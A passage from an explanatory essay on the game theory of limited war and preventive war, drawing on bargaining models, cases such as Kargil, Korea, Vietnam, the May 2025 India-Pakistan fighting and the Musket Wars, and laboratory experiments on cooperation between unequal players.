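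The Kargil War of 1999 fits this pattern. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them out with artillery and air strikes, but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. Kapur doubts that a sense of nuclear safety explains such attacks. He thinks Pakistan, which has the weaker army, could risk a small attack because India would fear that a large response might lead to nuclear war. Costanzo cites Kapur's finding that Pakistani leaders expected their open nuclear status to deter India better than an undeclared one had.

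Making nuclear forces more secure could lead to more small wars if safety encourages them, but to fewer if danger does. Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that no single model fits every nuclear crisis, because crises differ in how tempting it is to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation.

### Restraint or speed

In Powell's model, using more force always adds to the risk. Schram (2025) drops this assumption in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. He reasons that long wars are more dangerous than short ones because they leave more time for accidents and misjudgments, and that wars between equals tend to last longest.

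In his model, a defender chooses how strong a force to deploy, which sets its chance p of winning a conventional war. At every moment the war may end in a nuclear exchange, at a rate n, or in a conventional victory for one side, at a rate α/[p(1 − p)]. The second rate is lowest when the sides are equal. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore

n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)]).

If n is 0.1 and α is 1, an evenly matched war (p = 0.5) has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. When p is 0.9, the chance falls to 0.9%, and the war is expected to last a little over a third as long. The chance is also 0.9% when p is 0.1 and the defender is almost sure to lose. A state that fears nuclear war can therefore reduce the danger by committing either much less force or much more.

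Schram offers the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 as an example of the second course. About 30,000 Soviet troops crushed the revolution in eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. Schram's other example is India's decision in 2019 to end the special status of the part of Kashmir it controls. India sent in at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police. Pressed to respond, Pakistan's prime minister asked his critics whether they wanted him to go to war with India.

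Neither case is strong evidence for the model. Both governments were mainly trying to control the people who lived there, which would have required a large force even if nobody had nuclear weapons. Schram notes many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and nobody outside the Indian government has seen its deliberations. Still, his model gives a good reason to doubt that fear of escalation always leads to gentler methods.

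He also finds that nuclear risk can make it harder for a defender to deter a challenge. The defender must make war unattractive to the challenger and must also be willing to fight it, but nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides. The risk helps the defender when both sides value the prize highly, as with West Germany, where the defender's willingness to fight was not the main difficulty. Over a lesser prize, the defender may need a bigger conventional force before it is willing to fight at all.

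### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement. On May 7 India fired missiles at nine places it described as terrorist camps. It said it had avoided Pakistani military sites and called the strikes measured and non-escalatory.

In May 2025, India tried to hurt Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival, without provoking a larger war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that coercing such a rival requires a conventional option that can succeed militarily within the attacker's chosen limits on escalation. India did not keep to its initial limits. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft on the first night, though the two governments disagree about how many. Drone attacks and shelling followed, and by May 10 India was striking air bases deep inside Pakistan,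 including one near the army's headquarters, while Pakistan attacked military sites in India.

Other limits held. Neither army invaded, neither navy attacked, and the two air forces fired at each other mostly from their own sides of the border. Neither side used nuclear weapons, although Pakistan's military reportedly announced a meeting of the body that controls them. The defence minister then denied this. These limits rested on sharp distinctions, as Schelling's theory would predict. India's limit of striking only terrorist camps was weaker, because Pakistan did not accept India's description of the targets and had never agreed that India could strike them without a reply.

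The fighting stopped on May 10, after four days. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it, while India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues that India and Pakistan will probably need an outsider to give them a face-saving way to stop, because they don't use their established channels in a crisis.

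Over three crises, India's strikes against Pakistan have reached further each time. India answered an attack in 2016 with a raid just across the Line of Control in Kashmir, and another in 2019 with an air strike in Pakistan proper. In 2025 it hit Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, for the first time since the war of 1971. Each response set a precedent that can become a focal point in the next crisis. Drèze (2025), in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, took the fighting in May 2025 as a reason to distrust the safety that nuclear deterrence seems to offer.

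### Limits under strain

Vietnam is the best-known case against gradual escalation. From March 1965 to late 1968, President Johnson's government bombed North Vietnam in gradually heavier stages, but kept the bombers away from the Chinese border and, for much of the campaign, from the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong. It hoped that fear of worse to come would make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South, but North Vietnam sent more troops there. The failure is especially awkward for Schelling because his friend John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who shared his interest in using force to bargain, helped plan the bombing.

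The limited bombing was meant to put pressure on North Vietnam without bringing China or the Soviet Union openly into the war. China sent hundreds of thousands of support troops over several years, and the Soviet Union supplied missiles and trained their crews, but neither entered the war openly as China had in Korea. The limits probably helped prevent that, but the bombing could not make North Vietnam give up an aim it valued more than avoiding the damage. A gradual increase in pain is also a poor signal by Schelling's own standards, since it has no obvious stopping place and the victim can't tell what concession would end it.

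Some American commanders concluded that heavier bombing would have worked from the start, citing the raids of December 1972, which came just before the peace agreement. But by then the United States was demanding much less. It had accepted that North Vietnamese troops could stay in the South, where they won the war two years later.

A second objection is that commanders abandon restraint as soon as they are winning. This was largely true in Korea, of governments as well as commanders. The 38th parallel was as conspicuous in October 1950 as it was a year later, but in October the UN command expected an easy victory and Washington let it cross. A focal point shows an army where it could stop, but the army has no reason to stop there unless going farther looks dangerous. After China intervened, Truman returned to the limited aim of defending the South. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander,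 wanted to widen the war to China, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

Truman's retreat also complicates Osgood's advice to limit the aim first. The United States expanded its aim in Korea when unification looked easy and reduced it when unification became difficult. A government trying to gain as much as it could would behave this way, and there is little sign that the aim had a fixed limit.

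Some apparent restraint may have been weakness. The Communist air forces would have had trouble reaching Pusan or Japan in strength, because their bombers were vulnerable and American aircraft kept wrecking the airfields in North Korea. Their sparing those targets is therefore poor evidence of a tacit bargain. Weakness doesn't explain American restraint as well. The United States had bombers that could reach the Chinese airfields, and its government knew about the Soviet pilots and could have exposed them at any time. American leaders did want to save their atomic bombs for a possible war in Europe, but that can't explain why they didn't attack the airfields with ordinary bombs or why they kept the Soviet pilots' involvement secret.

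## Why, in theory, can restraint fail when one side grows much stronger?

The arguments for restraint so far mostly assume that each side can hurt the other badly. If one side becomes much stronger, the weaker side may no longer be able to punish it, or the stronger side may be able to get rid of its rival for good. A side that is losing its lead may also attack while it can still win. Patience usually supports restraint in repeated games, but it can make a side more likely to try to eliminate its rival or to attack before it loses its lead.

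### When the weaker side can't punish enough

In Axelrod's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cheats a grim trigger opponent falls from 3 points a round to 1. Suppose B becomes so weak that by defecting it can only push A from 3 down to 2.8. A small country that closes its market to a very large one might be in this position. A still gains 2 points by defecting today but loses only 0.2 in each later round, so A cooperates only if

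3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2.8δ/(1 − δ).

For A to keep cooperating, δ must now be at least 2/2.2, or about 0.91, instead of 1/2. If δ is 0.9, A gets 30 points from cooperating and 30.2 from defecting.

B can't solve this problem by being more patient or more determined, because A's restraint depends on how much A stands to lose. If B can't push A below 3, no δ is high enough to keep A restrained. The folk theorem still applies, but A's minmax value has risen from 1 to 2.8, and no equilibrium can give A less than that.

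B may still be able to keep A's cooperation by offering A better terms and accepting less itself. Suppose both normally cooperate, but in one round out of four, chosen at random, A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 3.5 points and B 2.25. If A defects in a round when both are supposed to cooperate, it gains 2 points but loses 0.7 in every later round, so a δ of about 0.74 is enough to deter it.

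Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two armed groups that repeatedly decide whether to attack each other. When both groups know exactly what peace and war are worth, peace can last only if each prefers it to a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent. Giving one group more weapons makes such an attack more attractive to that group, so inequality in weapons always makes peace harder to sustain. The weaker group has more reason to be cautious, but its caution doesn't preserve peace because one attacker is enough to start a war.

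### When the stronger side could remove its rival

When punishment is weak, a side loses little by cheating, but the game continues. A much stronger side may also be able to end the game.

Suppose restraint gives A 3 points a round. If A attacks, it gets −10 in this round. With probability q the attack removes B as a rival, and A gets 5 in every later round. Otherwise A gets 1 in every later round. Restraint is better if

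3/(1 − δ) > −10 + [5q + (1 − q)]δ/(1 − δ).

The table shows how likely success must be before attacking becomes the better choice.

| δ | Value of restraint | A attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| **0.85** | 20 | never |
| **0.9** | 30 | 86% |
| **0.95** | 60 | 67% |
| **0.98** | 150 | 57% |

An attacker with a 70% chance of success would therefore hold back if δ were 0.9 but attack if it were 0.95. As δ approaches 1, the chance of success an attacker needs falls towards 50%.

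When one side might eliminate its rival, patience makes war more attractive, the opposite of its effect under grim trigger. The attacker suffers the losses of war once and may then gain in every later round, so the more it values the future, the less those losses matter relative to the gains.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, make this argument about war in general. Both sides have a short-term reason to settle, since fighting is wasteful. But if doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow, a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. War can follow even if neither side is mistaken or irrational. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extend the argument to rivals who deal with each other indefinitely and cannot enforce long-term arms agreements.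 In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), McBride and Skaperdas find that open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important, and report a laboratory experiment that supports this.

The result depends on how much A would lose by attacking. At a δ of 0.98, certain victory is worth 245 points before subtracting those losses, compared with 150 for restraint, so A won't attack if its losses would exceed 95 points. This is why a second-strike capability can protect a country that would lose any war. The example also assumes that no new rival appears after B is gone, since a new rival would reduce the value of winning.

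A country may also want to eliminate a rival to avoid the cost of a standing army. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that most models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of being ready to fight. Suppose two equal countries each have an income of 50 and must spend 15 of it on arms every year to deter the other, which leaves each with 35. A war would permanently reduce their combined income from 100 to 80, but the winner would get all of it and could stop arming. An even chance of winning is worth an average of 40 a year, more than the 35 each has in peace. A patient country would therefore prefer war, even without being stronger, unless the two could find a way to disarm that neither could exploit.

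In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterrence continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". As Powell notes, Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work. He worried about having to pay for it forever. He never ordered such a war.

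### Patience and hard bargaining

A long future can also make it harder for rivals to agree on terms. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma describes only half of the problem governments face. Before they can enforce a treaty on arms or trade, they must choose one of the many that would be better than none, and they will disagree about which.

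Suppose A and B could settle at once on 3 points each, but A prefers the arrangement that gives it 3.5. If A holds out, both defect for a round and A loses 2 points. There is a 50% chance that B then gives way, and if it doesn't, A settles for 3. The expected gain from holding out is 0.25 points in every later round. That is worth only 0.25 points today at a δ of 0.5, but 2.25 at a δ of 0.9, which is more than the 2 points lost, so a patient A holds out. If B reasons the same way, both may defect for a long time over a small difference per round.

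Fearon concludes that the patience rivals need to keep a deal can also delay it, through hard bargaining. He thinks this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than existing theories of cooperation did. Either side can bargain hard, whatever its strength, and doing so is not an attempt to eliminate the rival. But Fearon's argument weakens the general claim that rivals who care more about the future will cooperate more.

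### Why a fixed gap may lead to submission instead of war

If B knows that A could defeat it, B can offer concessions before A attacks. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting would. Much recent theory about war therefore concerns why the two sides sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

In the simplest model, A and B dispute territory worth 1 point. A would win a war with probability p, and whatever the outcome, A would lose cA and B would lose cB by fighting. A can expect p − cA from war and B can expect 1 − p − cB, so both prefer peace if A's share of the territory is between p − cA and p + cB. If p is 0.5 and cA and cB are both 0.1, both sides prefer peace when A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If p rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.8 and 1 and is just as wide.

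A fixed gap in strength that both sides understand therefore changes who gets what, without giving them a reason to fight. Suppose A holds half the territory and has a 90% chance of winning a war. A would rather fight than keep only half, but B will give up another 30% of the territory to prevent a war. Powell shows that B prefers to concede however much is needed, because B keeps what the war would have destroyed.

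A did not attack, but only because B gave way, and A took by threat roughly what it could have taken by force. The absence of war therefore isn't evidence that the strong hold back unless the terms of the peace are also considered.

B may submit gradually. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which land is itself a source of strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Suppose all the land yields 1 point per round, a war would cost B 1 point, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and δ is 0.9. Permanent control of all the land is then worth 10 points. If B holds half the land, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points to it. If B gives up 1% of the land, it gets 0.49 points this round and can still fight next round. Fighting would then be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9 points, or 0.9 × 3.9 = 3.51 now, so conceding is also worth 4 points. A can therefore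 take another 1% in every round without a war, until B has too little left to be worth fighting for.

In this model, B fights only if a small concession would cause a sudden loss of strength, as giving up a mountain pass might. How large the loss must be depends on how harmful war would be and on which side has more power to set the terms.

Settlements can also fail because one side doesn't know how strong or determined the other is. If B underestimates A's strength, B may offer too little. Powell doubts that such mistakes explain every war. After years of civil war, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, yet many civil wars continue. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s, but became readier to fight as it learned more about them. Powell concludes that some wars happen because the two sides can't trust each other to keep a settlement, even when they know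 each other well.

### When the balance is about to change

A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem, and a change in the two sides' relative strength can create one.

Suppose A is stronger than B but is about to lose its lead. In each of two equally weighted rounds, the two sides must divide a prize worth 1 point. A would win a war with probability pH in the first round but only pL in the second. A war causes a one-time loss of cA points for A and cB points for B, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

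If A fights in the first round, it can expect 2pH − cA. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first round. In the second round B won't let A have more than pL + cB, because B would do better by fighting than by conceding more. A therefore fights if

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war now, pH, is 0.9 and war costs each side 0.1, so that fighting now is worth 1.7 to A. If A's chance of winning will later fall to 0.7, peace can give A up to 1.8, so A has no need to fight. If it will fall to 0.4, peace can give A at most 1.5, so A attacks.

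B can expect only 0.1 from this war, so it would concede more to prevent it. It could promise A the whole prize in the first round and three quarters of it in the second. A would get 1.75 and B 0.25, so both would do better than by fighting. But in the second round B could get 0.5 by going to war, so it would no longer accept 0.25. A can foresee this and has no reason to believe the promise.

Political scientists call an attack of this kind a preventive war. A attacks to avoid the peace that B will be able to demand in the second round, in which A gets no more than 0.5. With its old strength, A could have insisted on at least 0.8. A has no later attack to fear, since no war takes place in the second round of this model. Real governments may fear both a later attack and later coercion, and *Putin's Preventive War*, which applies this logic to the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, includes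 both among the motives for such wars.

Powell states the general condition for this breakdown. War follows if the amount the rising side can get by fighting will increase by the next round by more than both sides together would save by avoiding war. When A's chance of winning falls to 0.4, B's prospects from fighting rise from 0.1 to 0.5. That increase of 0.4 is more than the 0.2 that peace would save, so war follows. When A's chance falls only to 0.7, the increase is 0.1, and the two sides can settle.

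With more than two rounds, patience again makes war more likely. Suppose A's chance of winning is 70% in the first round and 40% from the next round on, and a war permanently destroys 10% of the prize. By fighting in the first round, A can expect 0.63 points a round. If A keeps the peace, B can offer it the whole prize in the first round but no more than 0.46 points a round after that. At a δ of 0.5, the large first share makes peace worth up to 1.46 points to A, compared with 1.26 for war. At a δ of 0.9, peace is worth at most 5.14 points and war 6.3.

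Powell finds that when the sides are very patient and fighting destroys 10% of the prize, any lasting drop of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If fighting destroys 20%, the drop must be more than 25 points.

A large advantage from striking first can cause war in the same way, even between equals. A side that negotiates instead of attacking gives the other side the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden increase in the other side's strength. This resembles the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but here the two sides can't settle even if both know everything about each other.

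### How large the change has to be

These examples use large, sudden changes in power, which may be uncommon. Powell raises this doubt about his own theory in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A country that suffers an economic setback can spend a larger share of its remaining income on arms, so the balance of military power may change much less than the balance of wealth.

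The rising side may also be able to pay more in advance. In the two-round example, A fights partly because B can't offer it more than the whole prize in the first round. If B could borrow 0.25 from abroad and add that to its offer, A would get 1.75 from peace. B could repay the loan out of the 0.5 it will receive in the second round and still have more than it would get from war. Credit or foreign aid can therefore prevent a war even when promises can't.

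Powell recounts that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson attribute some coups to the lack of such payments. In a bad year, the rich lose relatively little from a coup. A government that represents the poor can cut taxes on the rich to zero, but this may not be enough to prevent a coup unless it also promises low taxes in later years. The rich know that the government will raise taxes again once the economy recovers and a coup becomes harder. They may therefore seize power while they can, although both groups would be better off if the promise were believable.

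Krainin (2015) shows that slow changes can also cause war if they last long enough. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a round for thirty rounds, from 70% to 40%. War destroys 10% of the prize and δ is 0.99. Fighting now is worth 63 points to A. Peace would be worth only about 60 points, even if B gave A the whole prize in each of those thirty rounds, because B could insist on a 54% share afterwards. A therefore does better by fighting now, since it takes the whole decline into account and not just the small change in each round.

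Krainin also finds that a slow decline may lead to war only after a delay, so years of peace during such a decline are weak evidence that the stronger side has accepted it. But slow changes matter only to governments that care a lot about the distant future. At a δ of 0.9, fighting now would be worth 6.3 points to A in this example, while getting the whole prize for thirty rounds would be worth about 9.6, so the end of the decline would hardly matter.

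### Build-ups that everyone can see

In the examples so far, the rising side has no control over its own rise. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid changes in power come from decisions to build up military forces, and that a rival can deter such a decision.

In the two-round example, A starts with a 90% chance of winning. If each side's share in peacetime equals its chance of winning, B gets 0.1 in each round, or 0.2 in all. If B openly starts a build-up that would cut A's chance to 40%, A will attack before the weapons are ready. B can then expect only 0.1, minus what it has spent on the build-up, so it does better not to start one.

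Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* stresses that a country that decides to build nuclear weapons may need many years to produce them, which gives its enemies time to act. If they can see the whole program, the threat of preventive war should deter the country from starting it, so neither the change in power nor the war takes place.

Secrecy makes war possible again. If B could build up unnoticed, it would get 0.1 in the first round and 0.6 in the second. A knows this. If A believes there is a probability s that B is secretly arming, peace is worth 1.8 − 0.5s to A, compared with 1.7 for war. A therefore attacks once s is above 20%, even if B is probably innocent. According to Kocher, Debs and Monteiro use this logic to explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which was meant to stop a nuclear weapons program that did not exist.

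Kocher is hopeful about the United States and China. Economic growth alone seldom frightens a rival. The United States, for example, did not treat Japan's and West Germany's rapid growth in the 1980s as a military threat. China already has nuclear weapons, and it could not hide the decades of work needed to build a navy that could operate worldwide. Kocher therefore thought the United States could deter such a build-up for the foreseeable future.

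This conclusion is less secure than the general argument. The threat of war deters a visible build-up only if the builder believes its rival would carry it out. Nuclear weapons make that hard to believe, because a preventive war against a nuclear-armed country could harm the attacker far more than losing a naval lead would. The threat is most credible when the weaker side can't retaliate effectively, but the peace it produces is then another form of submission, in which B stays weak because A would attack if B tried to become stronger.

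### When unequal strength makes peace easier

Inequality can also help keep the peace when each side is unsure what the other will do. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, this uncertainty arises because the two groups have slightly different information about the value of peace. Each group's information may be very accurate, but neither knows exactly what the other has seen. A group that wants peace may worry that the other thinks peace is worth slightly less and is about to attack, or that the other has the same worry about it.

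Whether peace survives these worries depends on two amounts for each group. The first is how much the group would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of staying at peace. The second is how much it would save by attacking, rather than being caught by surprise, when its opponent attacks. Peace lasts if both groups prefer it to launching a surprise attack and the product of their first amounts is greater than the product of their second amounts.

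Suppose permanent peace is worth 30 points to each group, while war leaves only 28 points for the two to share. The invented payoffs below show how they might divide those 28 points.

| | Each of two equal groups | Much stronger group | Much weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks by surprise** | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| **Both attack** | 14 | 26 | 2 |
| **Suffers a surprise attack** | 4 | 25 | 1 |

If the groups are equal, each would lose 6 points by attacking a peaceful opponent but save 10 points by attacking when the other attacks. Multiplying the two groups' losses gives 36, while multiplying their savings gives 100. Because the second product is larger, peace fails, even though both groups would prefer it to a successful surprise attack.

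If one group is much stronger, the stronger group would lose 3 points by attacking a peaceful opponent and the weaker group would lose 27. Each would save only 1 point by attacking when the other attacks. The product of the two losses is 81, while the product of the two savings is 1. Peace lasts easily in this case because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group would do so badly in any war that striking first hardly helps it.

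The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. If the stronger group could get 31 points by attacking and only 30 from peace, it would attack even if it had no fear of its opponent. Chassang and Padro i Miquel therefore reject the idea that a complete monopoly of force is best for peace, but they also warn that outsiders may do harm by trying to make two hostile groups equally strong.

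Their model leaves out bargaining and assumes that peace is worth the same to both groups, however unequal they are. If the stronger group could make demands, it would probably ask for more than an equal share of the benefits of peace. The weaker group might agree, and could then be exploited even if inequality kept it safe from attack.

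## Do experiments and history show restraint failing when power is unequal?

Experiments can separately test the several ways in which, in theory, restraint between unequal players can fail. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studied pairs in which one player's cooperation may matter little to the other. In each round, two online volunteers received 100 tokens between them and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the player's productivity and split the result equally. With a productivity of 1.6, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.8, but the partner gets 0.8 too, so a single round is a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma.

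Suppose both players have incomes of 50 and normally contribute everything. A player who stops contributing gains 10 tokens in that round but, once the partner stops too, gets 30 fewer tokens a round than under cooperation. With incomes of 75 and 25, the richer player gains 15 tokens by stopping and then loses only 5 a round, because the poorer partner has little to withhold. The table compares the δ needed for full cooperation, by this reasoning, with the contributions of the 203 pairs who finished the game.

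| Incomes | Productivities, in the same order | δ needed | Share of income contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 and 50** | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72% |
| **50 and 50** | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 73% |
| **75 and 25** | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 74% |
| **75 and 25** | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49% |
| **75 and 25** | 1.3 and 1.9 | none is enough | 46% |

Unequal incomes hurt cooperation only when they left the richer player with little to lose if cooperation broke down. In the last row, the richer player earns 75 tokens if nobody contributes and 72.5 if both contribute everything, so the poorer partner cannot enforce cooperation by threatening to stop contributing. These richer players contributed 40% of their income, and their poorer partners contributed 63%.

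*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports similar games with more than 1,600 people in Beijing. Pairs did best when the richer player was also the more productive one, as in the earlier experiment. But in games that paid a reward only if the pot reached a fixed level, unequal incomes always lowered the pairs' earnings. These games had no obvious focal point, since players could think it fair to contribute either equal amounts or equal shares of their income. Early on, many pairs fell short of the target or overshot it.

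### Power to punish and power to replace

A player may also be weak because its punishments do less damage. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues had 120 people in London play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each round, players could pay one unit to punish their partner. A weak player's punishment took one unit from the partner, while a strong player's took four. Everyone played one game with an equal partner and one with an unequal partner.

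Weak players cooperated in 70% of rounds with each other and in 77% with strong partners. Strong players cooperated in 84% of rounds with each other and in 78% with weak partners. Both types therefore cooperated more with strong partners, but the differences were modest. One likely reason they were not larger is that weak players kept their main ways to retaliate, since they could still defect in later rounds or refuse to play.

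Punishment did not make anyone more cooperative. When a strong player defected against a strong partner who had cooperated, the defector returned to cooperation 71% of the time if the partner did not punish, but only 22% if the partner did. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), groups with unequal power to punish cooperated as well as groups with equal power, but their stronger members earned more. A follow-up to the London experiment, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, found that strong players preferred to punish weak partners and that weak players punished strong ones less.

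In one experiment, exploitation became far more common when one player could replace a partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski studied groups of German students in which one central player played the Prisoner's Dilemma with two partners for 60 rounds. In some groups, the central player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a student who was sitting out and earning nothing.

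Extortion, which here means cooperating less than one's partners while still making it worthwhile for them to cooperate, was practised by 13 of the 29 central players who had this power and one of the 17 who did not. The extortioners with this power earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1. Even these extortioners earned less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have paid everyone. The 16 central players who had the power but did not extort earned 22.1 cents. They cooperated in only 52% of rounds, so they were not especially generous.

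### Attacking before the lead is gone

In these games, nobody could attack before losing an advantage. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied that option with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, a rising player makes an offer, and a declining player either accepts it or fights. A fight costs both players 5 tokens and ends the game, and the winner gets all 20 tokens. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

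For the declining player, fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to be generous in the second, so a declining player who cares only about tokens should attack. Because only the declining player can start a fight, neither player can attack for fear of being attacked first, and the experiment isolates the motive for preventive war.

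The experimenters also varied the cost of fighting and the declining player's initial chance of winning.

| Version of the game | Value of attacking at once | Declining players who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighting costs 9** | 7 | 27% |
| **70% chance of winning at first** | 9 | 41% |
| **Standard version** | 11 | 57% |
| **Fighting costs 1** | 15 | 72% |

The theory predicts no attacks in the first two versions and an attack every time in the last two. Instead, attacks became steadily more common as they became more valuable, with no sudden jump when their value passed the 10 tokens a rising player could offer. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, only 8% of declining players attacked.

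Binding promises about the second stage should have prevented every attack, but they reduced the attack rate only from 57% to 44%, partly because 42% of rising players' offers were still too low. Keeping the same partners for all 20 games reduced the rate to 37%. Letting players chat for two minutes before each game reduced it to 29%, although nothing they said was binding. Such talk may reassure governments less than it reassured students playing for about $10. Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, in which players who had more reason to care about the future launched more preventive attacks, as the theory predicts.

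### Muskets and the atomic monopoly

In the early 19th century, some Māori groups in northern New Zealand had muskets while their neighbors had none. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) describes earlier fighting between Māori groups as occasional, local and often light in casualties. After the northern groups began buying muskets from European ships, they raided groups without them and killed, enslaved or drove out many people. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

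Bas and Coe think these were preventive wars. The northern groups could expect European traders to reach their rivals soon. In their model, the incentive to attack depends on the chance that the rival will soon get the weapon, multiplied by how much this would reduce the attacker's chance of winning. Suppose a group with muskets has a 90% chance of winning, which would fall to 50% if its rival had them too, and war permanently destroys 10% of what they are fighting over. A patient group then attacks if it sees more than a 25% chance that the rival will have muskets by the next round.

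Weak punishment explains the raids at least as well as the preventive motive does. Muskets let attackers kill from a distance, and potatoes, also imported, fed them on long expeditions. A group that could win so easily had reason to attack even if it expected its advantage to last. Old grievances mattered too. Hongi Hika, the best-known northern leader, survived a defeat by Ngāti Whātua in about 1807 and beat them in 1825 with many more muskets. The wars died down in the 1830s, when most groups had muskets. Both explanations fit this, because by then the victims could shoot back and no group had a lead to lose. Bas and Coe infer the preventive motive from the circumstances and do not quote any Māori leader who expressed it.

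The United States had a greater advantage from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about building up a stock of bombs and dropping "one on Stalin", and senior officials seriously discussed preventive war. Some historians think the likely losses looked too great, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and had few bombs. Others think Americans would have found an unprovoked attack immoral.

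Bas and Coe suggest that the United States also thought it had more time. American intelligence expected the first Soviet test in about 1953 and saw only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. In the musket example, a 2% chance that the rival gets the weapon reduces the attacker's expected chance of winning by only 0.8 percentage points, far less than the 10% of the prize that war would destroy, so waiting makes sense. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, before the United States had prepared for war.

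Bas and Coe admit that their model can't show which explanation is right, but they note that the United States needed only about two years to rebuild its forces once it decided to do so after 1949. It could therefore have been ready earlier if it had thought the matter urgent. If they are right, the United States was postponing a decision about war without ruling war out.

### Can nuclear arsenals still survive an attack?

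Since then, the main protection for a weaker nuclear power has been its second-strike capability. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that this protection is eroding. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a missile in a hardened silo. By 2017 better guidance had raised the chance to about 90%.

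If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hit or missed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate. The change matters most to countries with small arsenals. At the 2017 rate, the chance of destroying every silo would be 13% for a country with 200 silos and 82% for a country with 20.

A country can respond by hiding its missiles on submarines or trucks. Lieber and Press answer that the United States could follow every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. They also think that drones, radar satellites and faster data processing have made mobile missiles easier to find than they were in 1991, when American-led forces struggled to find Iraq's. But an attacker has to find almost all of a country's missiles at about the same time. A single American missile submarine can carry around 90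 warheads, so missing one like it would be a disaster. Lieber and Press accept that the most powerful countries can still protect their forces, but expect weaker ones to struggle.

A few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang calculated that China's ability to retaliate after an American first strike had never been assured. He concluded that China's leaders had set a very low standard for deterrence and relied on American uncertainty about whether a strike would destroy every weapon. The United States never attacked China, and it did not attack Russia after Lieber and Press published a model in 2006 in which a surprise American strike could destroy Russia's whole long-range nuclear force. Even a government that believed the model would have risked losing its own cities if the model was wrong, and it had little to gain from attacking.

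Missile defense makes it riskier to rely on a few surviving missiles. If a shield has an 80% chance of stopping each missile, it has a 64% chance of stopping both when two are fired, but only about a 1% chance of stopping all of them when 20 are fired. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. The US agency that runs spy satellites has also launched more than 200 since 2023, which should make mobile missiles harder to hide.

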